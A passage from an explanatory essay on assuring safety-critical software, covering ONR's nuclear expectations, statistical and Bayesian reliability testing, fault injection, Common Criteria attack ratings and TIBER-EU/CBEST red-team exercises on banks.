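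A British study group reached a similar view while IEC 61508 was still a draft. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reported the group's conclusion that conformance to the standards of the time could not by itself confirm that a system was fit for its purpose.

### The two parts of the British nuclear demonstration

ONR therefore expects two things from an operator that relies on safety software. *Production excellence* means showing that the supplier did good work at every stage, from the first specification to the installed system. The supplier should follow current standards, run a proper quality management system and test every function. *Independent confidence building* is a thorough examination of the finished software by a team independent of the supplier.

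Both parts use process and product evidence. Production excellence includes the supplier's own tests of the product, and the independent team checks how the supplier worked as well as what it delivered. The two parts differ mainly in who does the checking and how. Wherever reasonably practicable, the independent team should use different methods from the supplier's, since a method that missed a fault once will probably miss it again. The team normally starts only after the supplier has finished its own checks and corrections, so that it examines the software the plant will use.

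Strong evidence from either production records or independent checks may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. Even when production records are excellent, the whole team may have misunderstood something, because its reviewers may share the programmers' assumptions. Independent checks examine the product itself but miss some faults, so a clean result is much more reassuring if the product probably had few faults to begin with.

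If the operator finds weaknesses in the supplier's process, it has to compensate with work aimed at those weaknesses, and it can't also count that work as an independent check. For example, if engineers analyse the code to make up for poor reviews, the independent team needs a suitably different analysis, perhaps with another tool.

This also explains why ONR isn't satisfied when the independent team finds many faults and the supplier corrects them all. Suppose the team's methods catch two-thirds of the faults in a program. If the team finds two faults, about one probably remains after the supplier's corrections, but if it finds 40, about 20 probably remain. Finding that many is also evidence that the supplier's process let through far more faults than it should have, which weakens the argument for production excellence.

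ONR therefore requires the operator to re-examine the production process thoroughly and check for similar errors elsewhere. The operator must then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works. This can be expensive, and it gives a supplier good reason to find its own faults first.

A clean result can also come from a weak examination. ONR expects the independent team to show that its techniques are adequate before using them, and to be especially thorough when the techniques are new. Some teams can't use their best techniques because the manufacturer of an off-the-shelf device won't release its source code. ONR then wants the operator to show that it made reasonable efforts to get the code and that no reasonably practicable alternative exists.

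### The best case for process evidence

Careful development can prevent faults that tests would miss. A tester who works from the requirement "close the valve above 160°C" may never disconnect the sensor. Someone reviewing that requirement might ask what happens if a wire breaks, and the designers could deal with the problem before anyone writes code. Version records matter too, because a test is little use if technicians then install a different version of the program. A different compiler version can also produce slightly different executable code from the same source code.

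Testing alone isn't enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that catastrophic failures of an airliner must be so rare that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate that rarity without other information. They argue that careful development provides some of it. If assessors already have good reason to think that software has few or no critical faults, a realistic amount of testing can justify much more confidence than it could alone. This seems to me the strongest argument for process evidence, though the initial confidence still needs its own justification.

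According to Holloway, as of 2013 investigators had not attributed any fatal accident on a commercial aircraft to a software error, after about two decades under the predecessor to DO-178C. Software had also made flying safer. Systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground had nearly eliminated crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into terrain, which were once among the most common kinds of accident.

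This is good evidence that the industry's methods as a whole can produce very safe software. It is much weaker evidence about DO-178C in particular, because airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots and a separate safety analysis, and no comparable fleet has software written under looser rules. Holloway adds that if we don't know why the approach has worked, it is hard to predict whether it will keep working. Littlewood and colleagues called the wider record of safety-critical computers successful but far too short to show that any of the systems was free from dangerous design faults.

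Holloway and Graydon report that the DO-178C committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on the specific reasons why. Its members disagreed even more about which objectives belonged at which level.

An alternative to DO-178C is hard to justify because it must ensure "an equivalent level of software safety" under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the guidance on airborne software from the European aviation regulator, EASA, and nobody has measured the level that DO-178C achieves. Standish (2020), in *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, warns that accepting only process evidence can exclude some technical solutions. Standish developed a method for combining different kinds of evidence, tried it on British defence projects, and concluded that it could match the compliance of a full process-based approach. Because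 the method relies on people's judgements of the evidence, this result does not show that the software would fail equally rarely.

### Correct software with the wrong requirement

A program can meet all its requirements and still cause an accident if the requirements are wrong, so the phrase "software error" can be misleading. In the 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down when one sensor read high, as Boeing had designed it to do.

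Holloway and Graydon explain that the implicit argument in DO-178C equates correct software with safe software, on the assumption that a separate safety process has supplied the right requirements. If that process overlooks a hazard, developers may correctly implement a dangerous requirement. The same process also sets the software level, and setting it too low can lead developers to do too little checking. Littlewood and colleagues thought that errors made while specifying requirements generally had the most serious consequences.

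Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who stressed that even a mathematical proof can show only that a program satisfies a formal specification. Mathematics can't establish whether that specification "actually does something useful."

Most product evidence is open to the same objection, though people sometimes use it to argue for product evidence over process evidence. Suppose the chemist has changed the catalyst but the requirement is still to close the valve at 160°C. The testers would count every closure at 160°C as a success, so the shutdown program could have flawless development records, full MC/DC and a million successful tests, and the vessel would still burst.

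To find the mistake, someone has to compare the requirement with the plant. ONR expects the independent team to check whether the specification is adequate, so that team has a chance to ask about the catalyst. In aviation, this is mainly the job of the separate safety process. Holloway and Graydon doubt that this separation can last, because as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions, it becomes harder to judge the software's safety apart from the aircraft's.

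## What a run of tests without failure can prove

The operator can use *statistical testing* to put an upper limit on the shutdown program's probability of failure on demand (pfd), which nobody can calculate from the program's development records. Engineers simulate thousands of emergencies, drawn at random from those likely to occur at the plant, and count how often the program fails to close the valve. If it never fails, the number of tests determines how low a pfd the operator can claim.

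### How many tests a claim needs

A program with pfd p passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a pfd of 0.001, it would pass 100 tests about 90% of the time, so 100 passes are weak evidence that the pfd is lower than that. It would pass 4,603 tests only 1% of the time, so after that many passes, either the pfd is below 0.001 or the operator has been very lucky. Statisticians describe this as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001.

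For any confidence c, the tester sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − c and solves for n:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, showing with confidence c that a control's probability of failure per test is below p takes about −ln(1 − c) / p tests without a failure. Showing that the probability is below a limit ten times lower, at the same confidence, therefore takes about ten times as many tests.

| Claimed pfd | Tests for 50% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
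|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

TAG-046, ONR's guide to computer-based safety systems, gives the number of tests without failure needed to support a pfd of 0.0001 as about 46,000 for 99% confidence and about 7,000 for 50%. ONR wants the higher confidence when an operator uses the tests to justify the system itself, but the lower may be enough for the best estimates in probabilistic safety analysis. The same tests can serve both purposes. In a report for ONR, the ATLAS Consortium calculates that 46,052 passes also support a best-estimate pfd of about 0.000015.

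Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) report in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that British engineers tested the main protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed probability of failure per demand (pfd) of 0.001. By the formula, 5,000 passes would give slightly more than 99% confidence in that claim.

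It is easy to misread "99% confidence" as a 99% probability that the claim is true. The figure describes the test, and means that a program with a pfd of 0.0001 or worse would have at most a 1% chance of passing. To get a probability for this particular program, an assessor also needs a view of how good it was likely to be before the tests. (If every pfd between zero and one seemed equally likely beforehand, the two figures would almost coincide.)

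### What happens after a failure

Suppose the program fails one test and the engineers leave it unchanged. The tester now needs enough tests that a program with a pfd of 0.0001 would have only a 1% chance of failing *at most once*:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.01

Allowing one failure raises the number of tests needed to about 66,400, which is 44% more than for a run with no failures. The tester has to decide whether to allow that failure before testing starts. Someone who plans 46,050 tests, sees a failure and then extends the run to 66,400 has given a bad program two chances to pass. A program with a probability of failure on demand of 0.0001 would then pass about 1.6% of the time instead of 1%.

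In practice, few people would leave a known fault in a safety system. ONR expects engineers to correct any failure and retest the revised version, and Bishop and Povyakalo say the retest has to start from scratch. The earlier tests were passed by a different program, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program.

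Restarting the count can still be too lenient. If the program failed on test 1,000 and then passed 46,050 tests after the repair, it would have run 47,050 tests in all, far fewer than the 66,400 it would need if the repair had changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes earlier work by Littlewood and David Wright that makes the same point. To claim a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed, Littlewood and Wright's method requires 4,602 demands if none fails. If one fails, it requires 9,229, because it counts the failure and assumes that the repair had no effect.

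That assumption is cautious if the repair did nothing, but not if it made the control worse. An assessor could guard against both possibilities by asking for a full run of tests without failure on the repaired version, and enough tests in total to offset the earlier failure.

### What must be true of the tests

The formula takes four things for granted, and the result can be badly wrong if any of them is false.

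The tests must resemble real use. An *operational profile* lists the kinds of demand a system will face and how often each occurs. In the chemical plant, most emergencies might begin with a failed cooling pump and very few with a wrong ingredient. Testers should draw their test cases in the same proportions.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 successful tests divided among five kinds of demand. If the testers' expected mix of demands is right, the tests support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.001 at 95% confidence. The testers expected one kind to make up only 0.2% of demands, so it got six tests. A program that failed on 39% of demands of that kind would have a 5% chance of passing all six. If this kind actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the supported pfd rises to 0.39 × 0.102, or about 0.04, which is 40 times higher.

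Running 300 extra tests of the rare kind, a fairly small addition, would be enough for the original claim to hold despite this mistake. An equally large error about one of the other kinds could still make the result up to 2.3 times worse, but 300 extra tests of every kind would protect against that too. Extra tests don't help if an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that defeat the control, because the attacker has no reason to follow the profile.

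The tests must also be independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect or predict the result of another. If testers run 4,605 different cases ten times each, they get 46,050 passes but only enough evidence for a pfd of 0.001. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

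ONR wants the system to start each test in the same state, so that the tests are independent. This suits a nuclear protection system that resets after every reactor shutdown. It is less suitable for a program that runs for months between emergencies and slowly fills its memory, because a tester who restarts the program before each test will never see it run out of memory.

The tested system must have the same configuration as the one in service, because no formula can correct for testing the wrong version. Tests of the program alone also leave out the sensor and the valve. If the program has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 and the sensor and valve together have one of 0.001, the pfd of the whole shutdown system is about 0.0011, and further tests of the program would hardly improve it.

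Finally, the testers need a reliable way to tell success from failure, which engineers call an *oracle*. This is relatively easy for a reactor, because every simulated emergency should shut it down. ONR warns that it can be difficult for other systems. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, 46,050 apparent passes support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no better than 0.0002. If it checks that a valve closed but not how quickly, the tests provide no evidence about late closure.

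Faster computers have made it more important that the test equipment can be trusted to detect failures. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that engineers can now simulate very long tests easily, so doubts about the oracle and other test equipment limit confidence more. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking a program is as likely to be reliable as not, and that there is a 2% chance the equipment would report a pass whatever the program did. Even a billion passes can't raise the assessor's confidence in the program above about 98%.

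Some engineers reject probabilistic testing of software altogether. Aviation specialists told the ATLAS Consortium that treating software as if it failed at random, like a biased coin, is wrong and leads to "exaggerated confidence in probabilistic testing". By contrast, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its top safety integrity level.

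The specialists are right that a program isn't random. Given the same input and internal state, it normally does the same thing every time. But emergencies arrive unpredictably. If one in 10,000 of the likely emergencies would trigger a fault, a test drawn at random from them has a one in 10,000 chance of failing. The coin is then a reasonable model of the random draw, though not of the program's behavior. The specialists' objection is strong where testers can't draw realistic cases at random or where the program's past affects its response.

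### Why ONR stops at 0.0001

ONR arrives at its limit of 0.0001 on the probability of failure on demand for a single computer-based system by "taking all relevant factors" such as complexity into account. This limit doesn't follow from the arithmetic of testing. At one minute per test, 46,050 tests take 32 days. Ten times as many would take less than a year, or about a month on ten machines, and would support a probability of 0.00001 if none failed.

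The four conditions become harder to meet as the claim gets stronger. Suppose the profile leaves out a kind of emergency that makes up one demand in 10,000, and the program always fails when it happens. The pfd is then at least 0.0001, however many tests the program has passed. To claim a pfd of 0.00001, the operator has to be confident that the profile doesn't leave out even much rarer emergencies. The same applies to rare errors in the oracle and to mistakes in the requirements.

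Littlewood and Strigini are often cited in support of a fixed limit, but in 2011 they said they had never proposed one. They called it absurd to apply the same limit to every system, since a nuclear protection system might in principle need only a few lines of code while air traffic control involves a huge network of programs. ONR says that better techniques could one day justify a lower figure, and it may already accept a lower best estimate in probabilistic safety analysis. A common limit is still useful to a regulator, because the mistakes that would make a very low figure wrong are mostly ones that nobody has thought of.

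The limit also affects how engineers design plants. Sizewell B's protection had to achieve a pfd of 0.0000001, a thousand times lower than ONR would accept from one computer. Its designers split the task between a main system with a pfd of 0.001 and a simple hardware-based backup with a pfd of 0.0001.

### One failure in a billion hours

Airliners have a stricter target, usually less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in any given system across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

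For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of demands. If the system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵗ. To support a claim, at 99% confidence, that it fails on average no more than once per billion hours, it would have to run for 4.6 billion hours without failing, which is about 525,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean run says about the future when the assessor knows nothing else about the system. After t₀ hours without failure, they put the chance of surviving another t hours at:

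t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure for a given time has an even chance of running that long again without failure. It would have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to have an even chance of surviving another billion.

Running many copies at once helps, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculate how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with an even stricter target, one failure per billion ten-hour flights.

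| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system, and that a single failure is too little data for a good estimate anyway.

Another idea is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 repairs. But the remaining faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

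Testing finds the faults that cause errors most often first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it reduces the error rate less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. In their example, about 16 days of testing could show that a system meets their target if it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second.

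The exception fits the chemical plant's shutdown well. The vessel overheats once in ten years, so a shutdown with a pfd of 0.0001 fails when needed once in 100,000 years, which is a little under a billion hours. The operator can test for this because the testers skip the ten quiet years between emergencies. A flight control program has no quiet years to skip, since it may process ten or more inputs every second. (Skipping them has a cost, because the sensor and valve can deteriorate while they wait, and only periodic proof tests on the plant will reveal that.)

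### Starting with some confidence

These calculations assume that the assessor knows nothing about the program except its test results. Usually the assessor also has evidence of careful development, which may justify some confidence that the program has no dangerous fault. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines that confidence with the test results.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, explain a simple version. The assessor first states a probability P that the program has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. If so, its pfd is zero and it will survive any number of demands. Otherwise it has some unknown pfd, q. After n successful tests, the chance that the program will survive the next m demands is:

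[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor doesn't have to estimate q, because the method uses whichever value gives the lowest chance of survival. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that a more complicated set of beliefs about q could not lower that chance further.

Suppose a company installs the same shutdown program in many plants and expects it to face 10,000 demands over its lifetime. The program has passed 1,000 tests, and the assessor is 90% sure that it has no dangerous fault. The table shows the calculation for three possible values of q.

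| pfd if the program is faulty (q) | Chance that a faulty program passes 1,000 tests | Chance that this program is faulty, after it passes | Chance that a faulty program fails in 10,000 demands | Overall chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | Nearly 100% | 0.0005% |
| 0.00025 | 78% | 8% | 92% | 7.3% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 9.9% | 9.5% | 0.9% |

A very bad program would almost certainly have failed the tests, and a very good one will probably never fail in use. The worst case is in between, at a probability of failure on demand of about 0.00025, where failures are rare enough to escape the tests but common enough to show up in later use. The program therefore has at least a 92.7% chance of surviving all 10,000 demands. An assessor who applied Littlewood and Strigini's formula to the test results alone would put that chance at 1,000 / 11,000, or about 9%.

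Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar rule of thumb for aircraft. If an assessor is 95% sure that a system has no critical fault, and it has run for n hours without failure, it is likely to survive another 10n hours. By Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, the chance is at least 96%.

If the program fails a test, the method's guaranteed chance of future success drops to zero. A faultless program can't fail, so the probability that the program is faultless falls from P to zero, and nothing then rules out a pfd close to one. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor can avoid this by stating more detailed beliefs, such as the probability that the pfd is below 0.0001. Even so, being cautious about everything left unstated can require many more tests. In one of their examples, the cautious method needs 46,861 successful demands to support a claim for which a fully specified set of beliefs needs 4,602.

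### How much the prior contributes

An obvious objection is that the result depends mostly on the assessor's initial confidence, known as the *prior*. In the example, the assessor began 90% sure that the program would never fail, and a thousand tests raised the guaranteed chance of survival from 90% to only 92.7%. With a prior of 50%, the same tests would guarantee only a 60% chance.

Littlewood and Strigini made this objection in 1993, long before the method had its present form. They considered an observer who watches a system run for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test. Salako and Muhammad also acknowledge that the beliefs an assessor supplies will strongly influence the result.

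Supporters can reply that the tests contribute much more over a shorter period. If the program will face only 100 demands in its first few years, 1,000 successful tests guarantee at least a 99.6% chance that it will handle them all without failure. The prior alone guaranteed 90%, so the tests cut the worst-case risk of failure from 10% to 0.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend starting with a few aircraft for a few months and using each period without failure to justify the next. They suggest that about 10,000 hours of testing might then be enough to begin.

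This is a good way to decide when to start, but it doesn't make the program any safer. If there is a fault, somebody may still be on board when it first appears. The company does gain a chance to stop while few people are exposed.

The prior also needs justification, which can come from the developer's record on similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). A developer would need eight faultless programs in a row to justify 90% and 18 to justify 95%. Those programs would have to be similar to the new one, but nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

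No one can be certain that the earlier programs were faultless either, since the developer has seen only that they haven't failed yet. Strigini and Povyakalo deal with this by allowing for a pfd that is close to zero instead of exactly zero. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed experiments to test the theory by checking whether confidence based on development standards leads to sound predictions of operation without failure. Until there is good data of that kind, an assessor can at least repeat the calculation with a lower prior. If a system is acceptable with a prior of 90% but not 50%, the decision depends mainly on the evidence for the prior, and more tests of the same length will do little to change that.

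## What attempts to break a control can show

Random tests imitate the emergencies a plant is likely to have. The operator can also invite people to attack the shutdown by looking for any condition in which the vessel overheats and the feed valve stays open. A single such condition would disprove the claim that the shutdown always closes the valve, however many random tests the program has passed. If the attackers find none, the value of that result depends on whether they could have found a weakness if there was one.

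In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's theory of evidence, we have evidence for a claim C only to the extent that it passes a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is" (Mayo, 2024). The *severity* of the test is the probability that it would find the flaw. Someone who spends one afternoon attacking a program in an unfamiliar language has little chance of finding a real weakness, so the failure of that attack is hardly evidence that the program is secure.

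Severity converts easily into odds. If attackers never report a weakness that isn't there, a sound shutdown always gets a clean result, and a weak one gets a clean result with probability 1 − s, where s is the severity. A clean result therefore favours a sound shutdown over a weak one by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s)

The ratio is 2 to 1 for a severity of 0.5, 10 to 1 for 0.9 and 100 to 1 for 0.99. Good's measure of the weight of evidence is the logarithm of this ratio.

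Some of Mayo's critics think severity should play no part in judging evidence once the result is known. They appeal to the Likelihood Principle, which says that only the probability of the actual result under each hypothesis matters. Mayo (2025) defends severity against them. The disagreement makes little practical difference when an attack fails, because both sides need to know how likely a weak control was to survive it.

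A successful attack refutes only the claims that cover it. If the attackers hold the valve open after logging in with an engineer's password that the operator gave them, the attack refutes a claim that the shutdown can withstand a malicious engineer. It refutes the same claim about outsiders only if an outsider could also get the password.

### Why random-test statistics fail against a searcher

A run of 46,050 random tests without failure supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.0001, as long as the tests resemble real emergencies. But the programmers might have left in a maintenance command that makes the program ignore the sensor for ten minutes. If a random input had a one in a billion chance of matching that command, the whole run of tests would have had about a 0.005% chance of triggering it, and it would hardly ever matter in an accidental emergency. An attacker who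 reads the code and can reach the plant's network, however, could make the shutdown fail every time by sending the command.

An attacker who knows of no particular weakness in a control may still break it by trying one possibility after another. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), a manual for people who certify the security of computer products, gives the example of a terminal protected by a numerical code. In the worst case the user picks a four-digit code, and the rules against repeated digits and simple sequences leave 5,026 possibilities. The terminal accepts 60 guesses an hour, and an attacker doesn't try the same wrong code twice, so the average attack succeeds in about 42 hours. This is true even though a single random guess succeeds with a probability of only about 0.0002, which would be a good probability of failure on demand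 for a shutdown system.

An assessor can't put failed attacks into the formula for random tests either, because the attempts are not independent. Attackers choose each one based on the last, and a hundred failures by one team may all come from the same mistaken belief about the program. Also, once somebody publishes a method that defeats a shutdown or an AI model's safeguards, people with much less skill can copy it. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from an industry group on secure devices, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and gives remote attacks much more attention than physical ones.

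An assessor can still reach a useful conclusion about attacks, but the conclusion has to specify the attacker's skill, access and time. For example, a well-designed attack can support the claim that an expert with the source code and a month to work would probably fail.

### Injecting faults into the shutdown

Engineers can test how the shutdown handles broken parts before they ask anyone to try to defeat it. They can use *fault injection*, which means deliberately causing a fault to see whether a control responds.

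The engineers begin by choosing a fault, such as a broken sensor wire. The Common Criteria manual lists many other ways to force a product into unusual conditions, including interrupting commands, filling logs, flooding the network and sending a console more alarms than it can handle.

Next the engineers write down what should happen when the wire breaks. The reading will drop from 140°C to the bottom of the scale. The designers meant the program to treat such a drop as a fault, so it should close the valve within five seconds and sound an alarm. The engineers need to write this before the trial, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. Someone who sees the valve stay open might decide that the program was right to wait for a second reading.

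For safety, a technician then fills the vessel with water before pulling the real wire from its terminal. In its simulator trials of the 737 MAX, Boeing left out the equivalent step of feeding in a false sensor reading.

While the fault is present, the engineers watch the whole plant as well as the valve. Finally they record what the trial did not cover. Four trials might give these results:

| Fault | Prediction | Result | Not covered |
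|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor wire disconnected | Valve closes within 5 seconds and alarm sounds | Valve closed in 4.6 seconds, but no alarm | A loose wire that keeps making and losing contact |
| Sensor reading frozen at 140°C | Program notices and closes the valve | Valve stayed open | A reading that drifts slowly |
| Power cut to the computer | Valve springs shut | Valve shut in 3.9 seconds | A brief dip in voltage |
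| Plant network flooded with traffic | Valve still closes within 5 seconds of the limit | Valve closed in 4.8 seconds | Flooding during a software update |

The second trial refutes the claim that the shutdown can cope with any single sensor fault. The vessel could burst while the screen showed a steady 140°C. The operator might add another sensor or have the program treat a perfectly constant reading as suspicious. Either change affects the other results, so the engineers should repeat all four trials.

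Fault injection shows how a control responds to a fault, but not how often the fault occurs, which the operator has to learn from maintenance records. It also tests only the faults somebody thought of. Combinations of faults soon become too numerous to try, since a list of 40 faults gives 780 pairs.

### Planting faults to check the testers

Severity is hard to judge because nobody knows how likely the testers were to find a real weakness. One way to estimate that likelihood is to have an engineer outside the test team hide some known faults in a copy of the program.

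If the testers find 18 of 20 planted faults, they have missed 10%. A real fault that was equally hard to find would also have a 10% chance of being missed, so if they find no real faults, the result favours "no such fault" by about 10 to 1. If they find only 8 of the 20, that chance rises to 60%, and the same result favours "no such fault" by only about 1.7 to 1. An assessor who initially thought such a fault was as likely as not would then be about 91% confident that there was none in the first case, and about 63% confident in the second.

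This assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones, but they are often easier to find. An engineer might invent 20 faults in an afternoon, perhaps by reversing comparisons and deleting checks. Real faults still in the program have already survived the programmers' reviews and tests, which probably removed the easy ones. If the testers would find 90% of planted faults but only 40% of real ones, they would claim odds of 10 to 1 when the result supports only 1.7 to 1. The engineer can reduce this problem by planting faults that earlier versions of the program contained, especially any that got past a review.

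Twenty faults is also a small sample. Finding 18 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99% for the true detection rate, so the real odds could be as low as 3 to 1 or as high as 80 to 1. The overall rate can also hide a weakness in finding one type of fault. For example, the testers might have missed two of the three planted timing faults but found all the others.

The testers should not know how many faults to expect, or they may stop once they have found that many. Somebody also has to make sure that the copy with 20 faults never reaches the plant.

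### How Common Criteria grades attackers

Common Criteria is an international scheme under which evaluators test the security of products such as smart cards. Almost any product will fail against an attacker with unlimited time and money, so the scheme grades how capable an attacker has to be to succeed. The evaluator scores each attack on five factors and adds up the points. The table shows some of the values.

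| Factor | Easiest for the attacker | Intermediate | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Under a month: 4 | A month or more: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Several bespoke types: 9 |

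A total of 9 points or fewer means an attacker of "Basic" ability could succeed. The next grades are "Enhanced-Basic" (10 to 13), "Moderate" (14 to 19), "High" (20 to 24) and "Beyond High" (25 or more).

Suppose an expert (6 points) needs three weeks (4) to find a way to disable the shutdown. The expert uses design documents that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), needs less than a day's access to the plant (1) and works on an ordinary laptop (0). The total is 14, so the attack is rated Moderate.

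Whether the shutdown passes depends on the level its manufacturer applied for. The third of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability assessment requires resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers, and the shutdown would pass at that level despite the recorded working attack. It would fail at the fourth level, which requires resistance to Moderate attackers. A pass means that the evaluators found no successful attack below the required number of points. Even at the fifth level, attacks of 25 points or more may remain.

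How hard evaluators look for attacks also varies with the level. The Swedish certification body explains in FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* that an evaluation at the second level would not consider attacks that need Moderate ability or more. Evaluators at that level need to report only the remaining weaknesses that are one grade above what the product must resist. A report that lists no Moderate attacks is therefore not evidence that none exist, because the evaluators were not looking for them.

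The points are conventions. The manual describes them as "not mathematically proven" and says that several weaknesses together may deserve a lower rating than any one alone. A single total also combines how hard an attack is to discover with how hard it is to repeat. Smart card evaluators score these separately, as GlobalPlatform's comparison shows. This seems better, since an attack that took experts six months to discover may take a layman with their script an hour to repeat.

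### Attacks on live banks

A bank's security depends on its staff as well as its products, and a laboratory can't test whether the night shift would notice an intruder. In January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made *threat-led penetration testing* compulsory for selected financial firms. In these tests, a red team attacks the firm's live systems and tries to defeat the controls as a real adversary would.

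The tests follow TIBER-EU, a framework that European central banks adopted in 2018, when the exercises were voluntary. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the firms must now run a test at least every three years. In Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), an official said that about 80 banking groups had already received notice to run one.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, because knowing would make the defenders, or "blue team", unusually alert. A separate company studies who might attack the firm and how. The head of the control team then chooses at least three scenarios, at most one of them speculative. The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed targets called flags.

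If the red team gets stuck, the control team may give it a "leg-up", such as a login. Otherwise the red team might spend all 12 weeks failing to get in and learn nothing about the defences inside. A flag reached after a leg-up shows what an intruder could do with a stolen login, but not whether an outsider could steal one. The red team therefore has to list every leg-up in its report.

The blue team learns about the test only when it is over. It then writes its own report, listing the red team's actions it detected, with the log entries. In effect, the red team's actions are faults planted for the blue team to find. If the red team took 50 actions and the blue team detected ten, a year in which the same blue team detected no real intruder gives the bank's managers little reason to think there was none.

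The Bundesbank's *TIBER-DE Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming in Germany* says a TIBER-EU test is "not a pass-fail test" and succeeds if the participants carry it out correctly. The attestation a firm receives under DORA gives the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and the documents the authority examined. It need not include a verdict on security, so a firm could receive the attestation even if the red team reached every flag.

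This makes sense if the aim is for firms to learn, since a firm that could fail would have a reason to prefer easy scenarios. Making the tests compulsory may create a similar temptation anyway. Richter and Wellischowitsch (2025), in *Biases in Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, an article published by Austria's central bank, warn that the tests could become a formality now that firms must hold them.

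Britain has a similar programme called CBEST, and the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 recent assessments. The red teams succeeded with 469 tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. They exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets, and help desks that did little to check who was calling. Poorly tuned monitoring made it harder for some firms to spot attacks early.

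Each of these successes disproves a claim a firm might have made about its controls, and several required no unusual skill. But the summary doesn't say how many tactics failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate or tell whether the firms are getting harder to attack. The firms also exceeded their targets, on average, in every area of threat intelligence, which means gathering and using information about likely attackers. They rated themselves on this, whereas the 469 tactics come from people who were trying to prove the firms wrong. The two findings don't conflict, because threat intelligence is a different skill from keeping intruders out.

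### HAWK and the price of an attack

The Common Criteria manual excludes attacks that depend on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm. Cryptographers mostly judge algorithms by publishing them and inviting anyone to attack them. HAWK was one such algorithm, a digital signature scheme that lets a recipient check who sent a message. Its designers included Leo Ducas, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), and wanted it to stay secure against quantum computers. They entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

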